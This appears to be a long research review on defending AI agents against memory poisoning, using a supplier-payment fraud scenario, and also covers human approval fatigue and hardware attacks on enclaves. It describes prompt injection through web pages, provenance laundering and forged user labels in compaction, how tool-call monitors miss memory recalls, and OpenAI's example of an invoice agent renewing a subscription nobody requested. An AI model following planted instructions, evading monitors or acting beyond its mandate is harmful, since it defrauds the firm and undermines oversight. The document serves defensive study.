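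As their operators described them at launch, none of the three keeps a user's data between sessions, so there is no stored memory to roll back to an older copy. An agent that has to remember a supplier for three weeks therefore needs to keep its notes somewhere else. The user's device, for example, could store the notes and send the relevant ones with each request, and the cloud operator would never hold them at rest.

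## Giving the agent less to remember and less to reach

An enclave would keep the cloud operator away from the payments agent's notes and bank credentials. Some engineers would first ask whether the agent needs them. If the agent never saves the notice about the supplier's new account, that notice can't mislead it three weeks later, and a thief can't copy a password from an agent that never held it. This protection doesn't depend on a detector recognising a false sentence or on a chip maker getting its hardware right.

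Companies have long tried to give each employee and program only the access its work requires, a rule called least privilege, and they can apply it to agents now. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-5), the US government's summary of the filings on agent security, reports wide agreement that basic security practice remains relevant but needs adapting to agents. This finding reflects the opinions of the organisations that filed, not test results.

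In its filing, Anthropic (2026) argues that the harm a successful attack does depends on the model's surroundings. A model that follows a planted instruction can do little harm in a sandbox with few tools, but a lot with broad file access and stored passwords. Anthropic advises firms to ask how much damage a compromised agent could do, since no model will resist every attack.

### Less to remember

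One employee's session produced the false note and another's used it, so giving each user a separate memory store would have prevented the fraud. One store per task would also have worked, because updating records and paying invoices are different tasks. Separation by user should also stop MINJA, which depends on shared memory. But separation by user fails if the same employee updates records and pays invoices, or if agents pass information through a shared folder. It also keeps useful corrections from spreading, so each colleague's agent has to learn them again.

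Expiry dates limit how long a planted note stays in memory. Idan Habler, the Cisco researcher, told Help Net Security that companies often mistake a memory's permanence for accuracy. He wants them to manage memories as strictly as passwords, with expiry dates and explicit authorisation. A two-week limit would have removed the supplier note before the payment, but a thirty-day limit would not have. Short limits also delete facts that stay true for years, such as payment terms. An attacker who keeps the web page online may get the note saved again. A firm could delete unconfirmed web content at the end of each session and keep what an employee has confirmed. The system would have to keep the original date whenever the agent rewrites a note, or each new summary would restart the expiry period.

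Firms can also bar passwords and keys from memory. A filter alone is unreliable. Agent Memory Guard, for example, missed access keys. Keeping secrets out of the model's prompt is safer, because the model then has none to save.

If the agent loads a file of standing notes, as OpenClaw does, the firm can make the file read-only for the agent, which would presumably have stopped the MemGhost emails. The operating system or storage service has to enforce the restriction, because an agent that can run commands as the file's owner could restore its own write access. An employee who maintains the file could still paste in a false account number. The agent also can't record what it learns, and giving it a second, writable store brings back the original risk.

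Finally, the agent can ask the user before it saves anything. The employee might then notice that a web page was about to change a supplier's account. But the 2025 attack on Gemini's memory used the user's routine "yes" as permission, so a request has to state exactly what the agent will save and its source.

### Less to reach

A credential broker is a separate service that holds long-lived passwords and issues temporary credentials. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes one design in which each task gets a token tied to the agent and the user who started the task. The harness exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one action. Neither the password nor the credential enters the model's context window, so a planted instruction can't make the model reveal them.

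After a break-in, the broker can refuse to issue new credentials, but OpenAI warns that those already issued keep working until they expire or someone revokes them. Stopping the agent doesn't revoke them. The broker also can't tell whether a payment makes sense. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the agent can keep working. The firm's rules may permit the vendor and the amount, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. The payment to the false account would likewise use a valid credential for an authorised task.

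The firm can also restrict where the agent can send data. If the agent can reach only the bank, the firm's ledger and the company register, it can't send the payment history to a stranger's server. Data can still leak through permitted channels. Anthropic gives the example of an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The bank has to be on the permitted list, so this limit wouldn't stop the false payment.

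Anthropic points out that an agent that makes payments doesn't need to be able to pay arbitrary recipients. The firm could limit payees by having its payment system accept only accounts listed in the ledger. OpenAI recommends placing such limits as close as possible to the effect they control, which here means in the payment system.

But the first employee had asked the agent to update the supplier records. If the agent could edit bank details in the ledger, it might have written the false number there, and the payment system would have accepted it. To prevent this, the agent would need read-only access to those details, and a person would have to make any changes.

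### Combinations of abilities

Abilities that are harmless separately can make an agent dangerous when combined. Simon Willison, who proposed the dual-LLM pattern, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a hostile email, follow its instructions and send the user's private messages to the attacker.

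Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities in one session:

- **A:** processing untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** changing state or communicating externally

If a task needs all three, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. An email assistant could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, running without real data, or sending a message only after a person has checked the draft. Meta's third ability is broader than Willison's and clearly includes making a payment, so the rule covers the supplier fraud even though no data leaks.

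However, the rule counts abilities per session, and the supplier fraud takes two sessions. In the first, the agent reads the web (A) and the supplier records (B), then saves a note in its own memory, which a developer might not count as a change of state (C). In the second, the agent can reach the bank (B) and make a payment (C), and it reads only the employee's request and its own notes. Both sessions appear to comply, but the false number still gets from the web page to the payment.

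Meta treats a new session as a fresh start because its context window is empty, but persistent memory carries old content into that session. The firm can close this gap by counting memory as untrustworthy input if any session that wrote to it had read outside text. The payment session would then have all three abilities, so a person would have to approve the payment.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover false information in an agent's answers, that users may approve requests without checking them, and that the rule is hard to apply to background agents that nobody is watching.

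In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger a consequential action. They also want to prevent the agent's output from manipulating its later behaviour, which would cover a note saved after reading a hostile page. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they propose six patterns for agents with narrower jobs.

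| Pattern | How it works | Remaining weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't handle requests that the list doesn't cover |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Outside data can still change what the calls contain, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A hostile document can still lie about itself |
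| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text | The reading model can still return false content |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Outside data can still change the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The reply can't respond to details in the prompt, and the retrieved data may still be hostile |

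Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of application, and reason about the security and usefulness of each design without measuring either. A secure design can be much less useful. In their safest design for a coding agent, the agent receives outside documentation only as a strictly formatted list of functions (with names limited to, for example, 30 characters), so it loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

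The action-selector pattern suits the payments agent. Its list of allowed actions might contain "pay this approved invoice", "show an invoice's status" and "send a change of bank details to finance". The model would choose the action, and ordinary software would take the account number from the ledger. A false note couldn't change the payee because the model would never supply an account number. But the agent also couldn't read a supplier's letter or help settle a disputed invoice, and those may be the jobs the firm wanted an agent for.

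### How far the guidance goes

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry group of AI developers, recommends limiting an agent to the actions and resources it needs. It says higher-risk uses may benefit from forbidding the full lethal trifecta, but warns that restrictions can make agents less useful. It also mentions one-time access to sensitive information and a "logged out" mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials.

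OpenAI's guide is more specific about payments, recommending an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. It also advises firms to isolate and review persistent memory. Anthropic recommends least-privilege credentials and keeping one session's memory from contaminating another's. It opposes writing particular agent designs into policy while companies are still experimenting, and argues that requiring approval for every action would remove much of the benefit of using an agent.

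These organisations have a commercial reason to keep agents capable, so their recommendation to limit their own products carries some weight. Their advice leaves much of the work to customers, who have to decide what each agent may access. They don't advise going without memory. The Forum describes persistent memory as valuable for advanced agents but warns that it lets a compromised state spread from one task to the next.

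### Do people read approval requests?

Many of these measures end with a person approving or refusing an action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well this works with 113 people from outside the software industry. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for.

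One group had to approve or refuse every action, and spent about eight seconds on each request. They approved 96 of 238 excessive actions, or 40%. Some of these were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the group allowed. But 35% let the assistant read their recent bank transactions, and 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Another group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall they blocked 40% of excessive actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided on every action. Yan added some people to the standing-rules group after the random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Participants had no real money or data at stake, and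 no attacker was trying to deceive them.

Programmers seem to be no more careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure shows little by itself because most commands are harmless. The website Hyrax and Hightower (2026) both describe a test that Anthropic ran with dangerous commands. Testers caught 13.6% of them, while an automatic classifier caught 89%. According to Hyrax, people caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to justify letting the classifier make most approval decisions by default, so independent researchers should repeat the test.

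Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, and infers that they read plans more carefully than single prompts. But users may reject plans because they disagree with how the agent wants to do the job. A plan to "pay the supplier's latest invoice" would also look correct to a careful reader, because it would not show the false account number.

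The wording of an approval request affects how useful it is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

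*Are You Sure?* (2026) reports that many of its 303 participants failed to notice when an agent was deceiving them, and recommends warnings that interrupt the user and are easy to check. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people can repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit or fatigue rather than trust, and that irreversible actions may need stronger warnings.

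The alternatives to constant permission prompts have drawbacks. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 permission systems, finds that the only alternative commercial agents tend to offer is AI checks, which users can't always control. Sandboxes need fewer prompts, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

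For the manufacturing firm, the evidence favours a few detailed requests over many vague ones. A request to change a supplier's account could show the old and new numbers side by side, with the source of the new one and a phone number already on file. Routine payments to accounts in the ledger wouldn't need a request.

### What the payments agent would lose

Few studies seem to have measured what an agent loses when it remembers less. The closest evidence in the memory research is a test by Karunanidhi in which trust weighting excluded the true answers and left the agent unable to answer almost any question. That is close to a worst case, because the agent had no other source of information.

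The payments agent has access to the firm's ledger, orders and invoices. If it forgets an account number, it can look it up again, and the ledger is a better source than its notes. It would be worse to forget what it has learned about the work, such as how one supplier numbers its invoices or which orders usually arrive in two deliveries. An employee could review these lessons and add them to a read-only file, but this takes time, and some lessons would never get written down.

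With these limits in place, the agent would research suppliers in a session that has no access to the bank, and the firm would delete the session's notes when it ended. When the agent found the false notice, it could only send the finance department a proposed change. An employee would phone the supplier, learn that the account hadn't changed, and reject the proposal. Three weeks later, the payment would go to the correct account in the ledger.

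The fraud would still work if the employee approved the change without phoning, or called a phone number from the fake notice. The false account number would then be in the ledger, and every later payment would rely on it. A new supplier is a harder case because the firm may have no trusted phone number to call.

OpenAI warns that people may also turn to less governed alternatives when controls make legitimate work difficult. For example, someone with an urgent invoice might paste it into a personal AI assistant that has none of these limits.

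## Whether a source label survives the agent's own rewriting

An action gate can stop the payment to the false account only if the supplier note still has its web-page label three weeks later. But the agent reworded the notice and saved the result under its own name. If the firm's memory system signs its entries, the note has the payments agent's valid signature, and a gate that checks only who wrote the note will let the payment through.

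Laundering occurs when data loses its untrusted source label because an agent summarises it, a tool echoes it or several copies repeat it. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about how to prevent it. Ouyang and Hou trace each memory back to the items that influenced it. Louck argues that an attacker can break such a trace, so the label has to come from the channel through which the data arrived, and nothing the agent does afterwards should be able to raise the label's trust level.

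### Three ways to lose a label

The simplest way for a source label to be lost is through the agent's own summary. Suppose the agent reads a false notice on a web page and writes down the new account number it gives for a supplier. The summary contains nothing suspicious, and nothing connects it to the web page unless the harness lists the page as a parent item.

A trusted tool can also repeat hostile input. Suppose the agent passes the false account number to a service that tidies up the firm's supplier records. The service returns a neat record with the same number, and the harness labels the record as the output of a trusted tool.

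An attacker can plant the same false number on a fake company website, in a trade forum and in an email. A memory system that treats agreement as evidence may then trust all three, even though one person wrote them.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often summaries misrepresent their sources. Six small open models turned outside content into memories, with instructions that didn't mention keeping track of sources. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, 96% to 100% of the resulting memories were laundered, meaning they presented the outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation. With one of the smaller models, 99% of the memories were laundered but only 8.3% of the attacks reached their goal. The laundered memories from the failed attacks could still mislead the agent later.

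Laundering can also happen during compaction, when the harness condenses a long conversation. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) examines nine released coding-agent harnesses. Five of them (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) turn the conversation into one string before a model summarises it, and mark each message with a text label showing who wrote it. They don't neutralise labels that appear inside untrusted content, so a line in a hostile web page can look like a message from the user. In the supplier case, the line might say that the employee has already approved the new account.

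The forged approval entered the summary as the user's own words in 87% to 100% of attempts on these five harnesses. This never happened on the other four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue), which keep the writer's role in a separate data field that can't be imitated in text. Their summaries often still included the hostile command, but attributed it to a document the agent had read.

The five harnesses discard the record of who wrote what before the model sees the text, so a better model can't recover it. Telling the summariser to ignore planted instructions stopped only 13% to 25% of the laundering. Dabirsiaghi had more success with ordinary code that checked everything the summary attributed to the user against the user's real messages, which the harness still had. This check caught 77% of the laundering and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate content. An easier fix is to neutralise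 the imitation labels before joining the messages.

Most of these tests used the harnesses' real summarising code on invented conversations. In the one test of a complete product, pi, the agent went on to run the attacker's command about half the time when the page contained a forged line, and never when it didn't.

### Tracing a memory to its parents

MemLineage, which Ouyang and Hou published in May 2026, combines signed entries and an append-only log with a derivation graph. Each memory in the graph points back to the earlier items that may have influenced it. Each link has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 that estimates the strength of the influence, and each item has a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number is worse. A new memory *c* gets its level from its parents:

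trust(*c*) = the highest trust(*p*) among parents *p* with *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ

A memory takes the label of its riskiest parent, counting only parents whose links are above the threshold τ. If every link from a web page to a later memory is above τ, the later memory is untrusted, however many summaries lie between them. Ouyang and Hou prove this one link at a time.

The action gate checks the memories that a sensitive request draws on. If any of them is untrusted, it can refuse the call or ask the user.

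The simplest way to set the weights is to assign 1 to every item the agent had retrieved when it wrote the memory. Another is to have a second model judge how much each item influenced the text. A third is to measure the main model's internal attention, which requires an open-weight model. Ouyang and Hou have not yet reported results for this third method.

The experiment compared three defence settings on three kinds of attack. In the first attack, modelled on AgentPoison, an outsider adds records without a recognised key. In the second, modelled on MemoryGraft, false records of past successes enter memory under the agent's name. In the third, the attacker writes only to outside sources, and the agent's summaries turn this material into a harmful memory. The table shows attack success rates.

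| Defence | Records from an outsider | False experience under the agent's name | Agent's own summary of hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Signatures and log only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| MemLineage | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The supplier note belongs in the last column, where a valid signature gives no protection at all.

These core tests replayed fixed sequences on a scripted harness with no live model calls, so each attack either always worked or never did. The results show that the gate applies its rules as designed, but they do not measure how often a real model would write such a summary or act on it. The MemLineage row also used the simplest weighting method, which gives every link full weight.

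### Why long chains need a lower threshold

An agent that regularly condenses its notes may rewrite the supplier note many times. Ouyang and Hou modelled a judge that gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 70% of the weight before it. After *k* rewrites, the latest link has the weight

*w*ₖ = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

so the fifth has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. The label survives only if every link is above the threshold.

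| Rewrite | Weight of the link | Untrusted label survives if τ = 0.5 | If τ = 0.3 | If τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.630 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.441 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.309 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.216 | No | No | Yes |

A threshold of 0.3 would look safe to a firm that tested up to four rewrites. At the fifth, the note would have no parent with a strong enough link, so MemLineage would by default treat it as trusted. The firm would need a threshold below about 0.22 to keep the label through five rewrites, and a lower one for longer chains. But with a low threshold, a web page that barely influenced a note can make the note untrusted.

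The falling weights are an assumption about how a judge might behave, and nobody measured them on a real judge. The simplest method avoids this problem because its weights don't fall, but it also counts parents that had no effect on the note.

Ouyang and Hou also list ways to get past the default settings. The system may fail to record a parent, or an attacker may persuade the judge to give the hostile parent a low weight. Stricter settings closed these gaps in the scripted tests. One such setting refuses any sensitive action based on a memory without parents, which would also block a payment reminder that an employee wrote directly into memory.

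The live tests were small. In one, an agent summarised an outside document and recalled only the summary in its next session. GPT-5.3-Codex took the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

Ouyang and Hou also ran six AgentDojo banking cases. The attack worked in only one of the six without a defence, so they changed the agent to trust instructions in tool outputs, and the attack then worked in all six. MemLineage stopped all six attacks, but the agent finished only two of the six tasks when the gate could only refuse payments. It finished four when the gate could replace the attacker's payee with one from a trusted bill.

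The manufacturing firm could use this kind of repair to replace the false account number with the one in its ledger. The test, however, used the benchmark's own answers as the trusted record. A firm would have to decide which of its records to trust.

### Tying authority to the channel

In June 2026, Louck proposed TMA-NM, a system that labels data instead of estimating influence. As in FIDES, software outside the model adds the labels when data arrives and passes an untrusted label on to anything derived from that data. TMA-NM also keeps the label when the agent saves a note for later sessions.

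The same rule applies to tools. The software can't track data inside the service that tidies up supplier records, so it gives the service's output the least trusted label among the inputs. If the agent passes in an account number from the web, the record the service returns is untrusted. The output is trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all its inputs are trusted.

Planted copies of the notice don't help the attacker, because TMA-NM's release rule requires either a user's approval or confirmation by two independent trusted sources. Independent sources must have separate identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. The firm's ledger and the bank's confirmation service could qualify, but two look-up services that copy the same company register would not. If the agent had already copied the false number into the ledger, and the ledger didn't store labels,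 the attacker would presumably have one of the two confirmations.

Louck states three theorems about such systems:

1. A gate that decides from a memory's content, or from a derivation link that rewriting can change, is open to laundering.
2. Without a label set at the time of writing, an attack is possible.
3. Labels bound to the channel, together with the release rule, are enough to stop untrusted memories from causing consequential actions without approval.

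He checked them with a program that explores every possible state of a small model. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a release threshold of two sources, and the program found no violation of the third theorem in its 3,270 reachable states. To extend this theorem to larger systems, he had the program confirm that no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one. He argues partly by hand that this holds for any number of memories and sessions, and leaves a complete machine-checked proof to future work.

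The first theorem depends on a formal model in which paraphrasing a memory can change its derivation link as well as its text. That is a fair assumption if a language model infers the link from the text, but not if the harness records the link when it puts an item into the prompt.

### The tests of TMA-NM

Louck also built a benchmark, MEM-INV-Bench, and used it to compare five defences on eight models from six companies. The table shows how often the attacker's action went ahead, as a percentage. The laundering column averages the three ways of losing a label.

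| Defence, as implemented by Louck | Direct attack | Laundering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Scoring the content | 0 | 68 |
| Lineage, in the style of MemLineage | 0 | 47 |
| Labels within one session, in the style of CaMeL and FIDES | 84 | 68 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 |

TMA-NM blocked all 192 attempts for each laundering method, which puts the true success rate of such attacks below about 2%. Like the other four settings, it allowed every legitimate action that had enough confirmation. Legitimate actions without confirmation needed a person's approval. In a separate test, removing the two-source rule lowered the share of tasks the agents completed from 96% to 77%, so the rule does a lot to keep the system usable.

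He also connected TMA-NM to Mem0, which uses a model to rewrite stored facts. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 attempts without a defence and in none with TMA-NM, and 95 of 96 legitimate actions went ahead in both cases. The labels survived the rewriting because TMA-NM kept its own record of them outside Mem0. A firm could probably store labels separately like this without adopting the rest of the design.

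The comparison with rival defences is weaker evidence, because Louck wrote both the benchmark and the simplified versions of the rivals. For example, he assumed that a CaMeL-style defence treats everything in memory as clean. Its results were the same as with no defence, which this assumption made almost inevitable.

The guarantees also assume that the software labels every channel correctly. Louck tested what happens when an attacker takes over some of the trusted sources. One compromised source wasn't enough, but two independent ones let 67% of attacks through. Requiring three confirmations brought the rate back to zero. Two compromised sources that shared an administrator also let 67% through, unless the system recognised the connection and counted them as one.

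TMA-NM must also know which memory supplied the account number in a payment request. In the main benchmark, each memory's origin was known from the set-up. Some supporting tests instead looked for matching text, and Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade the matching by disguising the value. An agent that pieced the number together from several notes could cause a similar problem.

### Keeping the label and enforcing it

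PPMF, a memory firewall that Xu and colleagues published in July 2026, also sets labels by channel and keeps them where the model can't edit them. It labels each claim within a memory separately, so one note can contain a trusted invoice number and an untrusted account number. Each claim gets the label of its least trustworthy source.

The gate then compares the label with the risk of the action. Outside content can support a search, but following a saved workflow requires at least the user's own history. Sending a message, making a purchase or changing a password requires a system-recorded confirmation from the user for that exact target. The supplier note could therefore help the agent find the right invoice but couldn't authorise the payment.

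PPMF let no unauthorised high-risk action through in any of the main tests, and nearly all confirmed actions went ahead. This result follows closely from the design of the tests, because the hostile cases never had a recorded confirmation and the legitimate high-risk cases always did. Most of the defences it was compared with were filters that looked for suspicious words, and Xu and colleagues did not test CaMeL or FIDES.

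The tests that removed parts of PPMF are more informative. With memories written by Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, attacks succeeded 86.7% of the time without a defence. A filter that looked for signs of the source after summarisation made no difference, because the summary had already dropped them. When the model mentioned the source in the text of each memory but the gate was switched off, attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time. Writing "from a web page" in the supplier note may therefore do little unless software outside the model acts on that label.

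The effect of label errors depended on whether labels were missing or false. When 20% of the provenance was missing, no attacks got through, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions succeeded. When Xu and colleagues forged 10% of the user confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. When 10% of actions were wrongly marked as low-risk, 11.2% did. The protection seems to fail roughly in proportion to the share of false labels, so attackers have a strong reason to target the labels.

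### What a log of tool calls misses

A firm without reliable labels might instead try to detect laundered memories from the agent's behaviour. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested whether a log of the agent's tool calls is enough. If an agent has to call a tool to recall a memory, the log shows a recall before any leak that depends on it. This held in all 289 successful attacks that met the test's conditions.

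Many systems search memory automatically and add the results to the prompt before the model runs, so the log of tool calls has no record of the search. A monitor reading that log can't see where the information came from, although it might still notice an unusual recipient.

Even when the log is complete, harmless sessions produce the same pattern as attacks, because recalling a customer's address and then sending an email is normal work. Across 13 models, 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions would have set off the alarm. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of alarms would be real. A rule that checked recipients flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside addresses, and combining it with the log still flagged 45%.

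Leong recommended the pattern as a first filter in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew that advice in the current one, which makes the negative result more believable.

Firms can fix the missing recalls by logging each automatic memory search as a separate event, which common monitoring tools already support. This would also help lineage systems such as MemLineage, which can't list a memory as a parent if nothing records that it entered the prompt.

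### Where the results conflict

Ouyang and Hou report that lineage stopped every laundering attack, while Louck reports that it let 47% through, but they tested different set-ups. MemLineage's usual set-up automatically lists the memories the agent has just retrieved as parents of whatever it writes next, so paraphrasing doesn't remove the link. In Louck's version, laundering removes the link, and the system then treats the memory as trusted. MemLineage also treats a memory as trusted when a parent is missing or its weight is too low, so Louck's criticism applies to those cases but probably not to the set-up behind MemLineage's main results.

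Louck also tested a stricter version on three models, which refused any action whose source was unclear. This reduced the success rate of attacks through the agent's summaries from 78% to 0%, but attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time. The system also blocked every legitimate action with an unclear source. Ouyang and Hou didn't test a trusted tool that repeats hostile input as a separate case, so MemLineage's performance against such attacks is unknown.

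The two approaches may be closer than the figures suggest. When the harness records every link with full weight, lineage passes on untrusted labels much as TMA-NM does. Louck himself says that a lineage system with labels bound to their origin would be a form of TMA-NM.

Designs also conflict over how much to label. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, rejects giving everything from a session the label of the session's least trusted source, because one web excerpt would make most of the session's memory unusable. It labels individual memories instead, which keeps more of them usable but can miss a source. It relies on a separate list of permitted actions to limit the damage from a missed source.

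Ouyang and Hou's test supports the concern about broad labels. They put trusted and untrusted material in the same prompt for 13 legitimate actions. A gate that labelled the whole prompt blocked all 13, while one that checked the source of each argument allowed nine. TMA-NM and PPMF both reported almost no lost work, but neither has been tested over months of ordinary use in which an agent mixes many sources.

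The designs also differ on what can make an untrusted memory trusted. TMA-NM accepts two independent sources in place of a person. *PerMIT* (2026) accepts only a person's confirmation, given after the system has displayed the exact text. The system then saves a separate, trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted. This creates a clear record of who approved what, but the protection depends on that one decision, and Yan's experiment showed that people don't always judge such requests well.

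An independent test would need researchers with no stake in any of these systems to run the original MemLineage, TMA-NM and PPMF code on the same live models and the same memory system. A separate team should learn how each defence works and design attacks adapted to it. The test should include all three ways of losing a label, at least five rewrites, and some channels with wrong labels. It should measure the whole path from the hostile page to the payment, and the legitimate work that each defence blocks.

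AgentDojo can't test this as it stands, because Ouyang and Hou found that none of its user tasks runs over several sessions. MemoryDojo covers several sessions, but it would need an extra case in which a trusted tool repeats hostile input weeks later. Researchers would probably learn the most from that case. If MemLineage with full-weight links matched TMA-NM on summaries but failed on the tool case, the dispute would be about one rule for tool outputs, which MemLineage could adopt. If it failed on summaries too, Louck's objection would apply to lineage much more generally.

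## Whether enclaves withstand attackers with access to the hardware

The payments agent's notes and bank credentials are safe from the cloud company only if the processor protects them from people who can open the server, because the company owns the building, employs the technicians and can take any server off its rack. Buyers could reasonably assume that the processor does this. Wilke (2025), a doctoral thesis on enclaves, says they are meant to lock out even the infrastructure operator, with memory encryption to prevent physical attacks.

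Intel and AMD designed their enclaves to resist passive physical attacks, such as removing memory chips and analysing them elsewhere. Their security claims explicitly exclude active tampering with a running machine, according to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025). Since 2024, researchers have shown that such tampering can be cheap. They also keep finding attacks that need only control of the server's software, a type of attack the companies do claim to resist.

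### Attacks on the memory bus

Data travels between the processor and the memory chips over the memory bus. The processor encrypts the data first, but on current servers the encryption is deterministic. The same data at the same address therefore always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*).

WireTap and TEE.fail, two attacks from 2025, build a dictionary that matches encrypted values on the memory bus to the data they represent. For example, if the bus carries 9c41 when a program stores 0 at an address and 27be when it stores 1 (made-up values), an attacker who works out this pairing from known data can later read secret data at that address without the key. BadRAM and Battering RAM instead make two addresses point to the same place in memory, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor doesn't guard.

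| Attack | Platform | Access needed | Reported cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | A chip on the memory module | $10 | Access to encrypted memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | The memory bus | Up to $1,000 | Intel attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | The memory bus | Under €50 | Reading and changing protected memory |
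| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | The memory bus and the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

The BadRAM figure comes from SecurityWeek, and the Battering RAM figure comes from KU Leuven, the university where part of the team works. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for WireTap and Battering RAM together. These figures cover equipment but not the researchers' time and skill.

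BadRAM uses a memory module that reports a false size when the machine starts. The researchers warned that an attacker with full control of the software could do the same remotely if the manufacturer had left the module's chip unlocked (Security Boulevard, *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM*, 2024). AMD's firmware now checks for duplicate addresses at start-up and reports the result in the attestation. Battering RAM gets past start-up checks because its device behaves normally until the machine is running (The Hacker News, 2025).

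*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attacks DDR5, the newer generation of server memory, so it matters most for a firm renting a machine now. The paper notes that earlier work had put the cost of observing a memory bus at about $170,000. The researchers took the attestation key from an Intel machine with fully up-to-date firmware, so checking the firmware version would not have helped. AMD's latest server processors can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from a device on the bus, and the researchers still extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine.

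### Attacks through software alone

An operator can also use a side channel, a leak through effects such as timing or memory use. *TDXRay* (2026) describes a hypervisor that recovers users' prompts from an Intel TDX virtual machine without reading its memory. Before a model processes text, a program called the tokeniser looks up each piece of the text in a table. The hypervisor can detect which parts of memory these look-ups use and work out the words from their sequence, with only one recording per prompt.

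The payments agent's tokeniser processes the whole prompt, including any notes the agent has retrieved. The supplier's account number could therefore leak each time the agent uses it, even if the model runs on a protected GPU. A vector search might also leak information, because the entries it reads often depend on the request.

Intel replied in an announcement, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), that developers can prevent this type of attack with software inside the enclave by following Intel's guidance. AMD reviewed the same research and, in its own *TDXRay*, classes the techniques as known, documented and out of scope. The researchers suggest oblivious RAM as a short-term measure, which disguises the addresses a program uses but slows it with extra memory accesses. The firm would have to ask whether its agent's tokeniser has such protection, because attestation only identifies the tokeniser's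 code.

Firmware updates help against side channels, but not permanently. According to *TDXploit* (2025), Intel had released an update that stopped all the known ways to run a TDX virtual machine one instruction at a time and observe each step. The paper presents new ways to do this.

Anyone who can watch the network may also learn something from encrypted traffic. If a service sends its reply one token at a time, an observer can use the size of each packet to estimate the length of each token, and can get clues from the timing about what the model is doing. The service could send tokens in groups and pad the packets to a fixed size, but this would use more bandwidth and delay the text slightly. Forough and colleagues list side-channel leakage during text generation as an open problem for enclaves.

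Several attacks published in 2026 go further and break AMD's protection outright. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) targets the Infinity Fabric, which connects the parts of an AMD processor. A malicious host misdirects traffic on it while the machine starts, so AMD's security co-processor sets up the protection incorrectly. The attacker can then read and change the virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack has a 100% success rate and doesn't require physical access.

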